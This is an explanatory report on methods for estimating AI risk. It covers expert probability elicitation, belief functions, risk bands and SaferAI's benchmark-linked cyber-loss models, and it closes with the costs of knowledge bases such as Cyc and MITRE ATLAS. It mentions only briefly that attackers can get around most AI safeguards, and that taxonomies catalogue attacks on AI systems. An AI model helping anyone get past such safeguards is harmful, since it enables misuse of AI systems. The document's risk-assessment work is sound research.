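Lohn cites a study in which sceptics gave a 0.1% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and a "concerned" group gave 25%. The study had only 22 participants and brought together people who disagreed about the risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). An ordinary panel might be less divided, but the two answers are useful for comparing the alternatives to giving a single number.

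One alternative to a single probability is a range. The theory of imprecise probability represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits Peter Walley and Isaac Levi with much of the theory's foundation. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines such a set, called a credal set, as closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). For a yes-or-no question, a credal set is a range of probabilities.

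An analyst who can't rule out either group's answer would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% to 25%. Unlike David, she doesn't say which values within the range are more likely.

When she gets new evidence, she updates every probability in the range. If the evidence is ten times as probable when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, her range becomes 1% to 77%. The range is now wider in percentage points, although she has learned something. A starting range of 0% to 100% would have stayed the same, so someone who expresses total ignorance this way can never learn from such evidence.

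### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's own proposal uses Dempster-Shafer theory. In this theory, Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

He illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one of the six sides certainly has a star, so your Belief that you will roll one is 1/6. Two certainly don't, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

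Lohn writes this as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N).

The concerned group's 25% could come from the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance and a Plausibility of 0.25, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with hardly any evidence either way and a Plausibility of 0.997. The two groups might even share a Belief of 0.0005, since [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1% and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. They would then agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only about the case against it.

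Nobody asked the groups for these numbers. Lohn suspects their Beliefs did differ, because the concerned group was swayed by cases where a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

The formula for probability, C/(C + N), fails when an expert has no evidence against the event. The triplet [0.01, 0, 0.99] describes someone who knows almost nothing, but the formula gives a 100% chance of catastrophe. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 50.5%, but it would also change the result for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] from 25% to about 50%. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends almost entirely on the conversion rule.

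Combining experts raises further problems. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and the analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against catastrophe, ignorance or a mixture. For a mixture, Lohn treats each expert as 30% reliable, multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance. The second expert's triplet becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

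If the remainders are all evidence against catastrophe, the experts' agreement that it will happen is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Their agreement that it won't is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
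|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Mixture | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Mixture | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Mixture | Logarithmic pool | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two answers can therefore give a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32, depending on choices the experts didn't make. The 0.042 is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule in effect starts from even odds and treats each answer as independent evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started from a background rate of 10%, their answers would instead be evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' rule would combine them to 28%.

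Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility can't always be read as the ends of a probability range. If one expert puts the probability at 15% or more and another at 20% or more, together they support a lower limit of 20%, not the 32% in the first row.

Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when sources conflict severely. In a variation on a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh, suppose a hospital's records vanish. One investigator is 99% sure that hackers did it and gives a software fault 1%. Another is 99% sure that an employee did it and also gives a fault 1%. Combining their judgments with Dempster's rule makes a fault certain, because it is the only explanation that both allow.

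Lohn acknowledges that these varied and sometimes paradoxical results are an important shortcoming. Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but specialists in AI risk have often read the same papers. Lohn suggests the logarithmic pool when experts share evidence.

His practical advice doesn't depend on any of these rules. Besides the probability, he would have policymakers ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. That is worth doing even if the experts answer in words, because their answers would show whether a 25% comes from strong arguments for catastrophe or from a lack of evidence against it. The case for asking experts to put numbers on Belief is weaker, since analysts have had far less practice at that than at estimating probabilities.

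### Bands that span orders of magnitude

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to choose a band of probabilities. The top band runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, and each band below it spans another factor of ten, down to 1 in 100 million. The published table has no band between that and 1 in a trillion, below which a single bottom band covers everything. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, the highest of which begins at 500 million deaths, and a table converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9.

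The framework is for assessing particular AI systems, but its scale also fits the question about existential catastrophe. At the highest severity, the sceptics' 0.1% gives risk level 8, since it falls on the border between two bands that both give that level, and the concerned group's 25% gives level 9. A reader who saw only the risk levels would think that the groups nearly agreed, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

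The top band is too wide to distinguish some of the panels' results. Saeri and colleagues' experts expected mitigations to cut one risk from 21.5% to 12%, and both figures are in that band.

Bands do save assessors from arguing over 3% or 4% when nobody can tell the difference. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to tell one low probability from another, and their own scale illustrates the difficulty. It lists four of a kind in poker as an example of the band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of being dealt that hand is about 1 in 4,165, which is above that band.

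When a team's estimates differ, its members compare their reasons and then keep the highest remaining estimate. The summary likewise shows the highest risk level found in any scenario. Using the highest value guards against understating a risk, but a more thorough assessment tends to produce a higher result even if the AI system is no more dangerous.

### The case for single numbers

Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind the Persuasion Tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that debates about AI policy assume the risks are large enough to matter, but that people rarely state the probability they start from. Two officials who both call a catastrophe "a real possibility" may have 1% and 30% in mind and never discover that they disagree.

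A numerical probability can also be compared with a limit. Wisakanto and colleagues mention aviation requirements that the probability of catastrophic failure stay below one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers couldn't check a design against a limit of "very unlikely". But the comparison is only as reliable as the estimate, and aircraft engineers can test components in ways that AI assessors can't.

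A forecaster's record can also show that her numbers were wrong, unless she always answers "0% to 100%". This advantage applies to forecasts of test scores or cybercrime losses, but hardly to forecasts of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

Defenders of single numbers also argue that a range doesn't remove false precision. An analyst who answers "0.1% to 25%" has to justify two numbers, and she may have no better reason for stopping at 25% than at 30%. Her best reply is that the endpoints need only be roughly right, which is true unless a decision depends on their exact values.

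### When the choice matters

Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent a loss of $100 billion, and the probability of that loss is somewhere between 0.1% and 25%. A buyer who cares only about average losses should pay up to $100 million at the low end and $25 billion at the high end. If the safeguard costs $50 million, she should buy it whichever end is right, and if it costs $40 billion, she should refuse it. She doesn't need a more precise estimate in either case. But if it costs $5 billion, she should buy it only if the probability is above 5%, so she would need a more precise estimate to decide.

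The buyer then needs a further rule. She could judge each choice by its worst average result in the range, which here means buying the safeguard. Under this rule, whoever sets the upper endpoint effectively makes the decision. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that such rules protect against ignorance of the probabilities but not against a severe risk whose probability is known. A buyer might still accept a well-established 1% chance of ruin because the average result was good, so she would need a separate limit on the worst outcomes.

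When the law sets a limit on risk, the burden of proof determines which end of an estimated range matters. With a limit of 1%, a range of 0.1% to 25% means refusal if the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, but approval if the regulator must show that it is above the limit. A single estimate of 5% would mean refusal under either rule, and readers wouldn't see how much depended on the choice of 5%.

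The difference between chance and ignorance matters most when the decision-maker can wait and learn, or faces the same risk many times. An insurer covering 20 hospitals would need larger reserves under David's view than under Carla's, although both expect the same average loss. For a single decision that can't wait, their 10% estimates lead to the same choice if only the average loss matters.

If there is time for a realistic drill, only David has a reason to pay for it. Suppose a safeguard is worth its price only if the attack has more than a 20% chance of success. Neither expert would buy it now. If the attack succeeded in one drill, David's estimate would rise to 42% and he would buy the safeguard, but Carla's would stay at about 10% and she still would not.

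## How elicited numbers fill a quantitative risk model

An insurer deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price needs an expected loss in dollars as well as a probability. That loss depends on how many criminal groups attack hospitals, how often they try, how often they succeed and what each success costs. Few experts could judge all of this at once. In the method that Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published in December 2025, experts estimate the quantities separately and a program combines them. The assessors work through six steps:

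1. Choose which scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Set a baseline for each quantity, without AI help.
4. Choose a benchmark whose scores will indicate how capable an AI system is.
5. Ask experts how each quantity changes as the AI system solves harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of annual losses.

### From a scenario to an annual loss

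A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The categories that the SaferAI team gives as examples allow 560 combinations, so the team keeps those that are realistic, have been common in the past, and are likely to change if attackers have AI. For each one, four quantities multiply to give the loss:

expected annual loss = number of groups × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

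The table applies this to the hospital example, with invented numbers. The 10% and 15% chances of success come from the earlier example in which AI help raises the chance of entry from 40% to 60%.

| Quantity | Baseline | With AI help | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 37% |
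| Damage per success | $2.0 million | $2.2 million | 1.1 | 9% |
| Expected annual loss | $40 million | $119 million | 2.97 | |

The expected loss almost triples, although no single quantity rises by more than half. The last column uses logarithms, which turn the product of the four ratios into a sum. For example, the share for attempts is ln 1.5 divided by ln 2.97, or 37%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides up the increase in the same way for nine scenarios of cybercrime and espionage.

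### The baseline and the benchmark

Baseline numbers come from police and government reports, security companies' statistics, press coverage and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each set. Much of this material is two or three years old, which suits a baseline because criminals made little use of AI at the time.

Murray and colleagues assume that no AI system available to attackers in the baseline could solve even the easiest benchmark task in their models. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 5 of the 40 tasks (12.5%) in the Cybench benchmark, and the easiest Cybench task in the models is the second easiest in the benchmark. The baseline may therefore include a little AI help, which would make the uplift look too small.

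The team considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two: Cybench, a set of security exercises, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which someone had offered a reward. The team wanted benchmarks that the best AI systems had not yet mastered, that researchers trusted, and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took on each exercise. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the ranking.

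Once the tasks are ranked, the organisers can ask what the parameter's value would be if a given task were the hardest the AI could do. A hospital panel might put the chance of entry at 42% for an AI system that can solve only the easiest of five exercises, and at 45%, 52%, 60% and 75% for systems that can solve up to the second, third, fourth and fifth. When a developer releases a new system, an assessor finds the hardest exercise it solves and looks up the value. For a system that solves up to the fourth exercise, the value is 60%, the figure used for the table above, and the panel doesn't have to meet again. This works until AI systems can solve all five exercises.

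### From experts' ranges to a distribution of losses

For every quantity, the program fits a curve to each expert's best guess, range and confidence. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For counts and amounts of money it uses the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6

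The expert's best guess becomes m, and the program chooses a and b so that the curve matches her range and confidence as closely as possible. Suppose her best guess is 20 attempts a year and the fitted limits, a and b, are 10 and 60. The mean is then 25, higher than her best guess because the range extends further above it than below. If three independent quantities each have a mean 25% above the best guess, the mean of their product is 1.25³, or about 1.95, times the product of the best guesses, so an analyst who multiplied the best guesses would report about half the expected loss.

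The program combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. It repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the loss. The analyst can then see how often the loss exceeded, say, $100 million.

In each draw, the program takes all the values from the same expert. Suppose Emma expects 200 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, and Farid expects 600 attempts with a 30% success rate. If each success causes a $2 million loss, the annual loss is $40 million on Emma's figures and $360 million on Farid's, for an average of $200 million. If the program chose an expert separately for each quantity, it would sometimes pair Emma's 200 attempts with Farid's 30%, a combination neither of them believes, and the average would fall to $160 million. Drawing from one expert at a time is equivalent to an equal-weight linear pool of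 the experts' totals.

The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss, but it doesn't include random variation from year to year. Even if everyone knew there would be 200 attempts with a 10% success rate, the number of successes could easily range from 12 to 28. So a 90% chance that the expected annual loss exceeds $1 billion is not the same as a 90% chance that next year's loss will exceed $1 billion.

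### A pilot with one benchmark and one parameter

The SaferAI team first asked its central question about a single parameter. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group completes one technical step of an attack on a large company. The 25% baseline came from professional forecasters in another study. The experts then considered five Cybench exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve.

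The online workshop lasted two hours. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The team excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

Overall, the experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the AI systems of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a system that could solve the hardest exercises. The experts were split into two groups that held separate discussions. The groups' final averages were almost the same for the easiest exercise, at 28% and 27%, but were 58% and 33% for the fourth. Across all five exercises, the groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, more than the uplift the experts expected from the systems of the time.

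The higher group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI system that can solve complex problems would help them a lot. The lower group argued that few criminals know how to use AI systems well, and that the exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas a real attack involves many connected problems.

Discussion seems to have widened the gap between the two groups' estimates. On the fourth exercise, the gap grew from 18 points in the private first estimates to 25 points after discussion. The organisers had assigned people to groups by employer rather than opinion, so each group's agreement was poor evidence that it was right. The groups were also tiny, with three experts in one and two in the other on the fourth exercise, so the gap may partly reflect who happened to be in which group. Discussion did seem to clear up one misunderstanding, when an expert changed their answer for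 the easiest exercise from 75% to 30%.

The pilot also showed that solving time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The third exercise took the fastest human team about three times as long as the second, but the three experts in the higher group who rated both exercises gave a slightly lower average for the third (39%) than for the second (42%). One of them thought the third exercise was more tedious than creative. Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

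### Nine cyber risk models

The larger study covers nine scenarios, from fraud by a lone amateur to espionage by a leading state. A human panel estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, in which a criminal group extorts money from a small or medium-sized company. The organisers approached 43 experts and nine accepted. The scenario had ten parameters and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with ranges and reasons. The organisers had already left out parameters with a baseline of 85% or more because AI could hardly raise them. For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts, which were language models instructed to answer as particular kinds of specialist.

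The human experts disagreed much more about counts and amounts, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about counts and amounts grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be an effect of scale, because a probability of 50% can at most double, while the number of groups could rise tenfold. The disagreement is serious for an insurer either way, because an error in the number of groups changes the estimated annual loss by the same factor.

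Some experts seemed unaware that their answers were unusual, as they showed little tendency to give wider ranges when they were far from the group's average. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert, asked about the effect of AI help, gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

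In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with help from the best AI systems of about October 2025 than without AI. The study's Cybench figure for those systems was 55%, but AI systems had reached 82% by the end of 2025, so the comparison is already out of date. The estimated losses were higher still for systems that could solve every task.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, extortion of large companies and state espionage. According to the simulated experts, the AI tools of the time would sometimes get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the curve fitting. The earlier curve, with limits of 10 and 60 and a best guess of 20, has a mean of 25. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 20 but narrows the limits to 10 and 30, the mean drops to 20. The expected number of attempts then falls by a fifth, although the simulated expert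 did not predict a fall. Similar distortions may have made some of the seven increases too small, so the count of seven is rough.

No single quantity accounted for most of the uplift across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. This is a reason against safeguards that address only one of the four quantities.

Murray and colleagues advise readers not to base decisions on the exact figures, and consider them more useful for comparisons and for setting priorities. For example, if each successful hospital attack really costs five times as much as the model assumes, both annual losses in the first table are five times too low, but their ratio is still 2.97. The methodology paper presents regulatory limits in dollars as one of the main uses of a risk model, but a ratio can't show whether a loss exceeds such a limit, and the present figures are not reliable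 enough to do so.

### Other ways to build a risk model

The Centre for the Governance of AI takes a different approach in two 2025 reports: *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, and a report on bioterrorism by Righetti. According to Murray and colleagues, both start from a hypothetical test result and estimate how much it would raise the risk of a catastrophe. One example supposes that AI help raises the share of science undergraduates who can complete a dangerous laboratory task by 10 percentage points, and estimates how much this would increase the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic.

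With the hypothetical test, experts don't have to guess whether a puzzle resembles a real task, because the test measures people doing something close to that task. They still have to judge how many of those people would want to cause harm and what would stop them. The SaferAI models include more of the steps between a test score and damage, but they require more guesswork about what the scores mean.

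The two projects also estimate different harms. The SaferAI figures are mostly about average losses from familiar attacks and the Centre's are about rare catastrophes, so their findings can't confirm or contradict each other. The SaferAI team favours attacks that have been common in the past and names AI worms among the new threats that its selection may miss. It considers this acceptable for a model that looks only a year ahead. A worm copies itself from computer to computer, so one release can damage thousands of organisations. Multiplying attempts by average damage describes this risk poorly if a few releases cause most of the harm.

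*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) estimates costs instead of probabilities. It looks for steps that take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources and estimates how much AI reduces their cost. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because a cost combines time, money and knowledge, which analysts must convert to a common unit. They concede that a cost model might give a simpler idea of uplift.

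### Splitting a harm into more steps

When a model multiplies the chances at several required steps, small differences add up quickly, as the table shows.

| Chance at each step | Three required steps | Ten required steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Ratio | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Few panels could reliably tell 0.8 from 0.9, but using 0.9 instead of 0.8 at each of ten steps triples the result. That is the worst case, where every error goes in the same direction. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor of 1.125, independently of the others, the typical error in the product of the ten steps would be a factor of only about 1.45. Splitting a harm into steps therefore works well when the errors are unrelated, but badly when an expert has a general bias, such as overrating defenders, that affects every answer.

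According to Murray and colleagues, narrow questions are easier to match to a benchmark and can reveal a bottleneck, a step that stops most attacks and where AI help would matter most. But experts who answer them may each imagine a different way of carrying out the attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it. They also leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers achieve it.

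Modelers also try to include only necessary steps. If attackers can skip a step that the panel gives a 50% chance of success, treating it as required halves the estimated risk. The models count each step as either a success or a failure, although real attackers can partly succeed, for example by stealing only some of the files they wanted.

A simple check would be to also ask the panel for the overall chance of success. If the probabilities of the ten steps multiply to 11% but the same experts say 30% when asked directly, they should find out why the estimates differ before anyone uses either number.

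### Paths and defences that the model leaves out

Attackers who fail by the modelled route may succeed by one the model omits. Suppose the ten modelled steps give an 11% chance of success, and a separate route that nobody thought of has a 10% chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.11 + 0.10 − 0.11 × 0.10 = 0.199, nearly double the modelled risk.

Engineers often add a "leak" term to such a model, a small probability that the harm happens in some way the model doesn't describe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. They partly compensate by keeping some steps broad, especially for state attackers, whose methods are often unknown. An expert estimating the chance of "gaining entry" can then allow for routes she couldn't list. This helps with variations on a known step but not with a different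 kind of attack.

Other omissions make the estimated risk too high. The models assume that every attacker has full use of the AI system, even if its developer has built in safeguards. If there were only a 50% chance that the hospital attackers could get past the safeguards, the expected loss would be halfway between $40 million and $119 million, or about $79 million. According to the paper, determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards, and a later version could include the chance of doing so.

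The models also leave out any improvement in defences in response to AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but the assumption becomes less reasonable the longer a model stays in use.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on success in the earlier steps. This is easy to get wrong because the attackers who pass one step are, on average, more skilled than those who started.

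Suppose half of all criminal groups are strong and have a 90% chance of success at each step, while the other half are weak and have a 30% chance. An expert who gives the average, 60%, for each of two steps gets 36% overall, but the true figure is (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 45%. With ten steps, she would get 0.6%, but the true figure would be 17%. To get the right answer, she has to notice that nearly all the groups remaining after a few steps are strong, and raise her later estimates towards 90%.

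Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability that each step succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded. They add that basing many estimates on the same benchmark score accounts for some of the remaining dependence between steps, because a more capable AI system helps with several steps at once. Neither measure ensures that an expert adjusts correctly, and the attackers in the example differ in skill even when they all have the same AI system.

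Dependence also affects the uncertainty. Suppose an expert is unsure whether defences are generally good or poor, so she thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.8 at every one of the ten steps or 0.9 at every one. The overall chance of success is then either 11% or 35%, with equal probability. If a program drew each step's value separately, it would get 0.9 at all ten steps only once in 1,024 draws on average. The average overall chance would fall only slightly, from 23% to 20%, but the analyst would wrongly conclude that 35% was almost impossible.

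The one-expert-at-a-time rule keeps a pessimist's answers together, which deals with this problem between experts but not within a single expert's uncertainty. Analysts could add a shared cause to the model, such as the general quality of defences. Murray and colleagues describe how to do this, but for simplicity they didn't use the more advanced methods in their cyber models. They also don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals.

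### Rare, very large losses

Suppose 999 out of 1,000 attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $5 billion. The average is about $6 million. An analyst with records of 100 such attacks would have about a 90% chance of seeing only $1 million attacks and estimating the average at $1 million. Experts who rely on familiar cases are likely to make the same mistake.

In principle, the experts' estimates of average damage should include such disasters. Murray and colleagues doubt that people can do this by intuition, and say their method probably underestimates the total when losses have a fat tail. Their use of a PERT distribution may worsen the underestimate, because it has a fixed upper limit. They chose bounded curves partly to rule out impossible values, which is sensible for a probability but questionable for damage that might run to billions of dollars.

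They recommend modelling extreme losses separately. In the hospital example, a panel could estimate the damage from an ordinary attack, then separately estimate the chance that one attack disables many hospitals at once. A regulator would probably find the second estimate more useful than an average raised slightly to account for such attacks.

### Benchmarks that do not resemble the real task

Among the nine models, uplift from current AI systems was largest in the phishing scenario, where an amateur deceives people by email. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can deceive anyone, so the estimators had to infer that ability from technical exercises. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of suitable benchmarks. The result may still be right, since AI systems plainly can write persuasive emails, but the benchmark scores contributed little to it.

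Even technical scores need a generous interpretation. The best system with detailed published results on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks in the SaferAI ranking, those in positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The experts were asked about a system that solves everything up to some level of difficulty and little beyond it. To fit the results to this pattern, the team added the five positions to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks from the start of the list whose positions total no more than that. Positions 1 to 14 total 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks. It had solved only two of them, along with three much harder ones.

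A second benchmark for each parameter might give a fuller picture, but it would require many more estimates. With five levels on each of two benchmarks, there are 25 combinations to ask about instead of five levels. One proposal is to ask only about the likely combinations.

Murray and colleagues concluded from the pilot that building more exercises of the same kind would not help. They would prefer uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI. Such studies are expensive, and nobody can run one with real state attackers. They can also test only existing AI systems, so experts will still have to estimate the effects of future ones.

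The SaferAI team hopes to publish predictions for uplift studies before the results are known, and to compare its models with data from security companies. One model, for instance, implies a substantial rise in extortion attacks per criminal group once AI systems master BountyBench. The cause of such a rise would be hard to establish because AI systems and criminal methods are changing at the same time. If no rise occurred, that would be evidence against the model, although better defences could also explain it.

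## What hand-built knowledge bases cost to build and maintain

SaferAI's nine cyber models needed thousands of estimates, any of which can go out of date. Every knowledge base has this problem, but some kinds of entry take much less work to write and replace than others.

### What an entry asserts

Hand-built knowledge bases fall into roughly four kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What an entry asserts | Example | What would make it wrong |
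|---|---|---|---|
| Rule base | If some conditions hold, a conclusion follows | If records are locked and there are no backups, expect payment | Cases that meet the conditions but not the conclusion |
| Taxonomy | A name covers some things and excludes others | "Regional hospital" means 100 to 500 beds | Nothing, strictly, though the boundary may be useless |
| Incident record | A source reported an event | Police reported an attack on Hospital H in March 2025 | No such report, or a mistaken one |
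| Causal map | One thing makes another more or less likely | Working backups make payment less likely | Adding backups changes nothing |

Rule bases sometimes contain numbers that look like probabilities. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, stored physicians' knowledge of blood infections as rules. In an example from Milton's *Knowledge Technologies* (2008), there is "suggestive evidence (0.7)" that a microbe with a certain stain, shape and growth pattern is staphylococcus. Michalewicz, Wierzchoń and Kłopotek (2017), in *Knowledge Acquisition, Representation & Manipulation in Decision Support Systems*, object that nobody had defined such numbers clearly, and that even if a reader treats them as probabilities, the results soon lose their meaning as the program combines rules. A risk model therefore can't simply multiply numbers taken from a rule base.

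A taxonomy's labels can mislead readers of an estimate. The Delphi panel of 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe from false information at 12.8%. MIT defines that category as false content that AI systems spread inadvertently, and puts deliberate disinformation campaigns in a different one. Someone who reads only the label could easily think the 12.8% includes those campaigns.

### Five knowledge bases

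The table describes five real cases. Most of them keep changing, so the sizes are approximate and apply only to the dates given.

| Knowledge base | Size | Who enters items | Rule for inclusion | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc (mainly a rule base) | 21 million axioms and rules in 2017 | Specialists employed for the purpose | Everyday knowledge that people take for granted | Free version withdrawn in 2017, commercial version continued |
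| MIT AI Risk Repository (taxonomy) | About 1,700 risks from 74 documents at the end of 2025 | A research team | The risk appears in a published classification of AI risks | Expanded several times since its launch in August 2024 |
| MITRE ATLAS (taxonomy) | About 15 attackers' goals and more than 60 techniques in late 2025 | Staff at MITRE, with outside contributors | Someone has used the technique in a real attack or a realistic demonstration | New entries on AI agents in October 2025 |
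| AI Incident Database (incident records) | More than 1,000 incidents by 2025 | Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide | An AI system allegedly played a part in harm or near-harm | Editors add incidents continuously |
| Modeling Transformative AI Risk (causal map) | Several linked diagrams | A small group of researchers | Specialists disagree about the claim, and the answer affects the risk | Summary report in 2022 |

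The sizes of the MIT repository and the AI Incident Database aren't comparable. The MIT repository's 1,700 entries include many versions of the same risk, because the team records each one as the source document describes it. The team then sorts the entries into seven domains and 24 narrower categories, which are the 24 risks the Delphi panel rated. A single incident in the AI Incident Database may have dozens of news reports attached. The number of incidents also depends on what journalists choose to cover, so a rise may reflect more harm, more coverage or both.

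MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, built ATLAS to describe attacks on AI systems. MITRE's older ATT&CK taxonomy describes attacks on computer networks in general, under 14 headings. Murray and colleagues used ATT&CK to divide their cyber scenarios into steps, so they didn't have to invent their own categories and security staff can recognise the steps.

Modeling Transformative AI Risk is the closest of the five to a model of AI catastrophe. Its diagrams connect disputed claims, such as how suddenly AI might improve, to possible disasters. Each connection takes one judgement to draw but can take many to quantify. The team concentrated on drawing the connections and left most of the probabilities for later work.

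### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In the 1960s and 1970s, a Stanford University group built DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the first expert system and says its success established that expert performance depends on extensive, explicit knowledge of a particular field as well as general methods of reasoning. Building an expert system for another field therefore required getting that knowledge from people and putting it into the program, a step that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

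Building a knowledge base by hand is slow partly because experts can't state everything they know. Suppose a hospital's head of security says she worries when a supplier logs in at an odd hour. A rule in a program must specify which hours are odd and which suppliers count. She might answer "after 10 p.m." and then remember that the laboratory's supplier always works at night, an exception she has made for years without thinking of it as a rule.

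Most experts can't write formal entries, so a second specialist, called a knowledge engineer, interviews them and writes the entries. Each rule then takes the time of two skilled people, and the engineer may misunderstand the expert. DENDRAL's team included a geneticist and a chemist as well as computer scientists.

MYCIN's successor, EMYCIN, showed how much of the work of building such a system goes into supplying its knowledge. Its developers kept MYCIN's general program and removed the medical knowledge, so that other teams would only have to add the facts and rules of their own field. Milton remarks that this was harder than it sounded.

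Michalewicz and colleagues met similar problems with SEAD, a Polish system for analysing data. The experts who supplied its rules were too cautious, especially about poorly understood subjects, and used the same words in different senses. The work took an extremely long time, and nobody could guarantee that the finished rules were complete or free of contradictions. Each rule also rested on some hidden assumptions, so it was only partly valid. These problems probably apply to AI risk too, since it is poorly understood and its specialists come from several fields.

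One way around the bottleneck is to let a program find rules in data, as an extension of DENDRAL did with examples of chemical measurements. But Michalewicz and colleagues warn that rules learned from a small sample tend to be long and over-specific, and the next sample may contradict them. A few dozen well-documented attacks on hospitals would be a small sample.

### What a statement costs

The best-known cost figures are for Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense, such as the knowledge that a person can't be in two cities at once. *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Mannheim, compares the early plan with the state of the project in June 2017.

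| | Early estimate | By June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 350 person-years | About 1,000 person-years |
| Content | 250,000 rules | 21 million axioms and rules |
| Entries per person-year | About 700 | 21,000 |
| Total cost | | $120 million |

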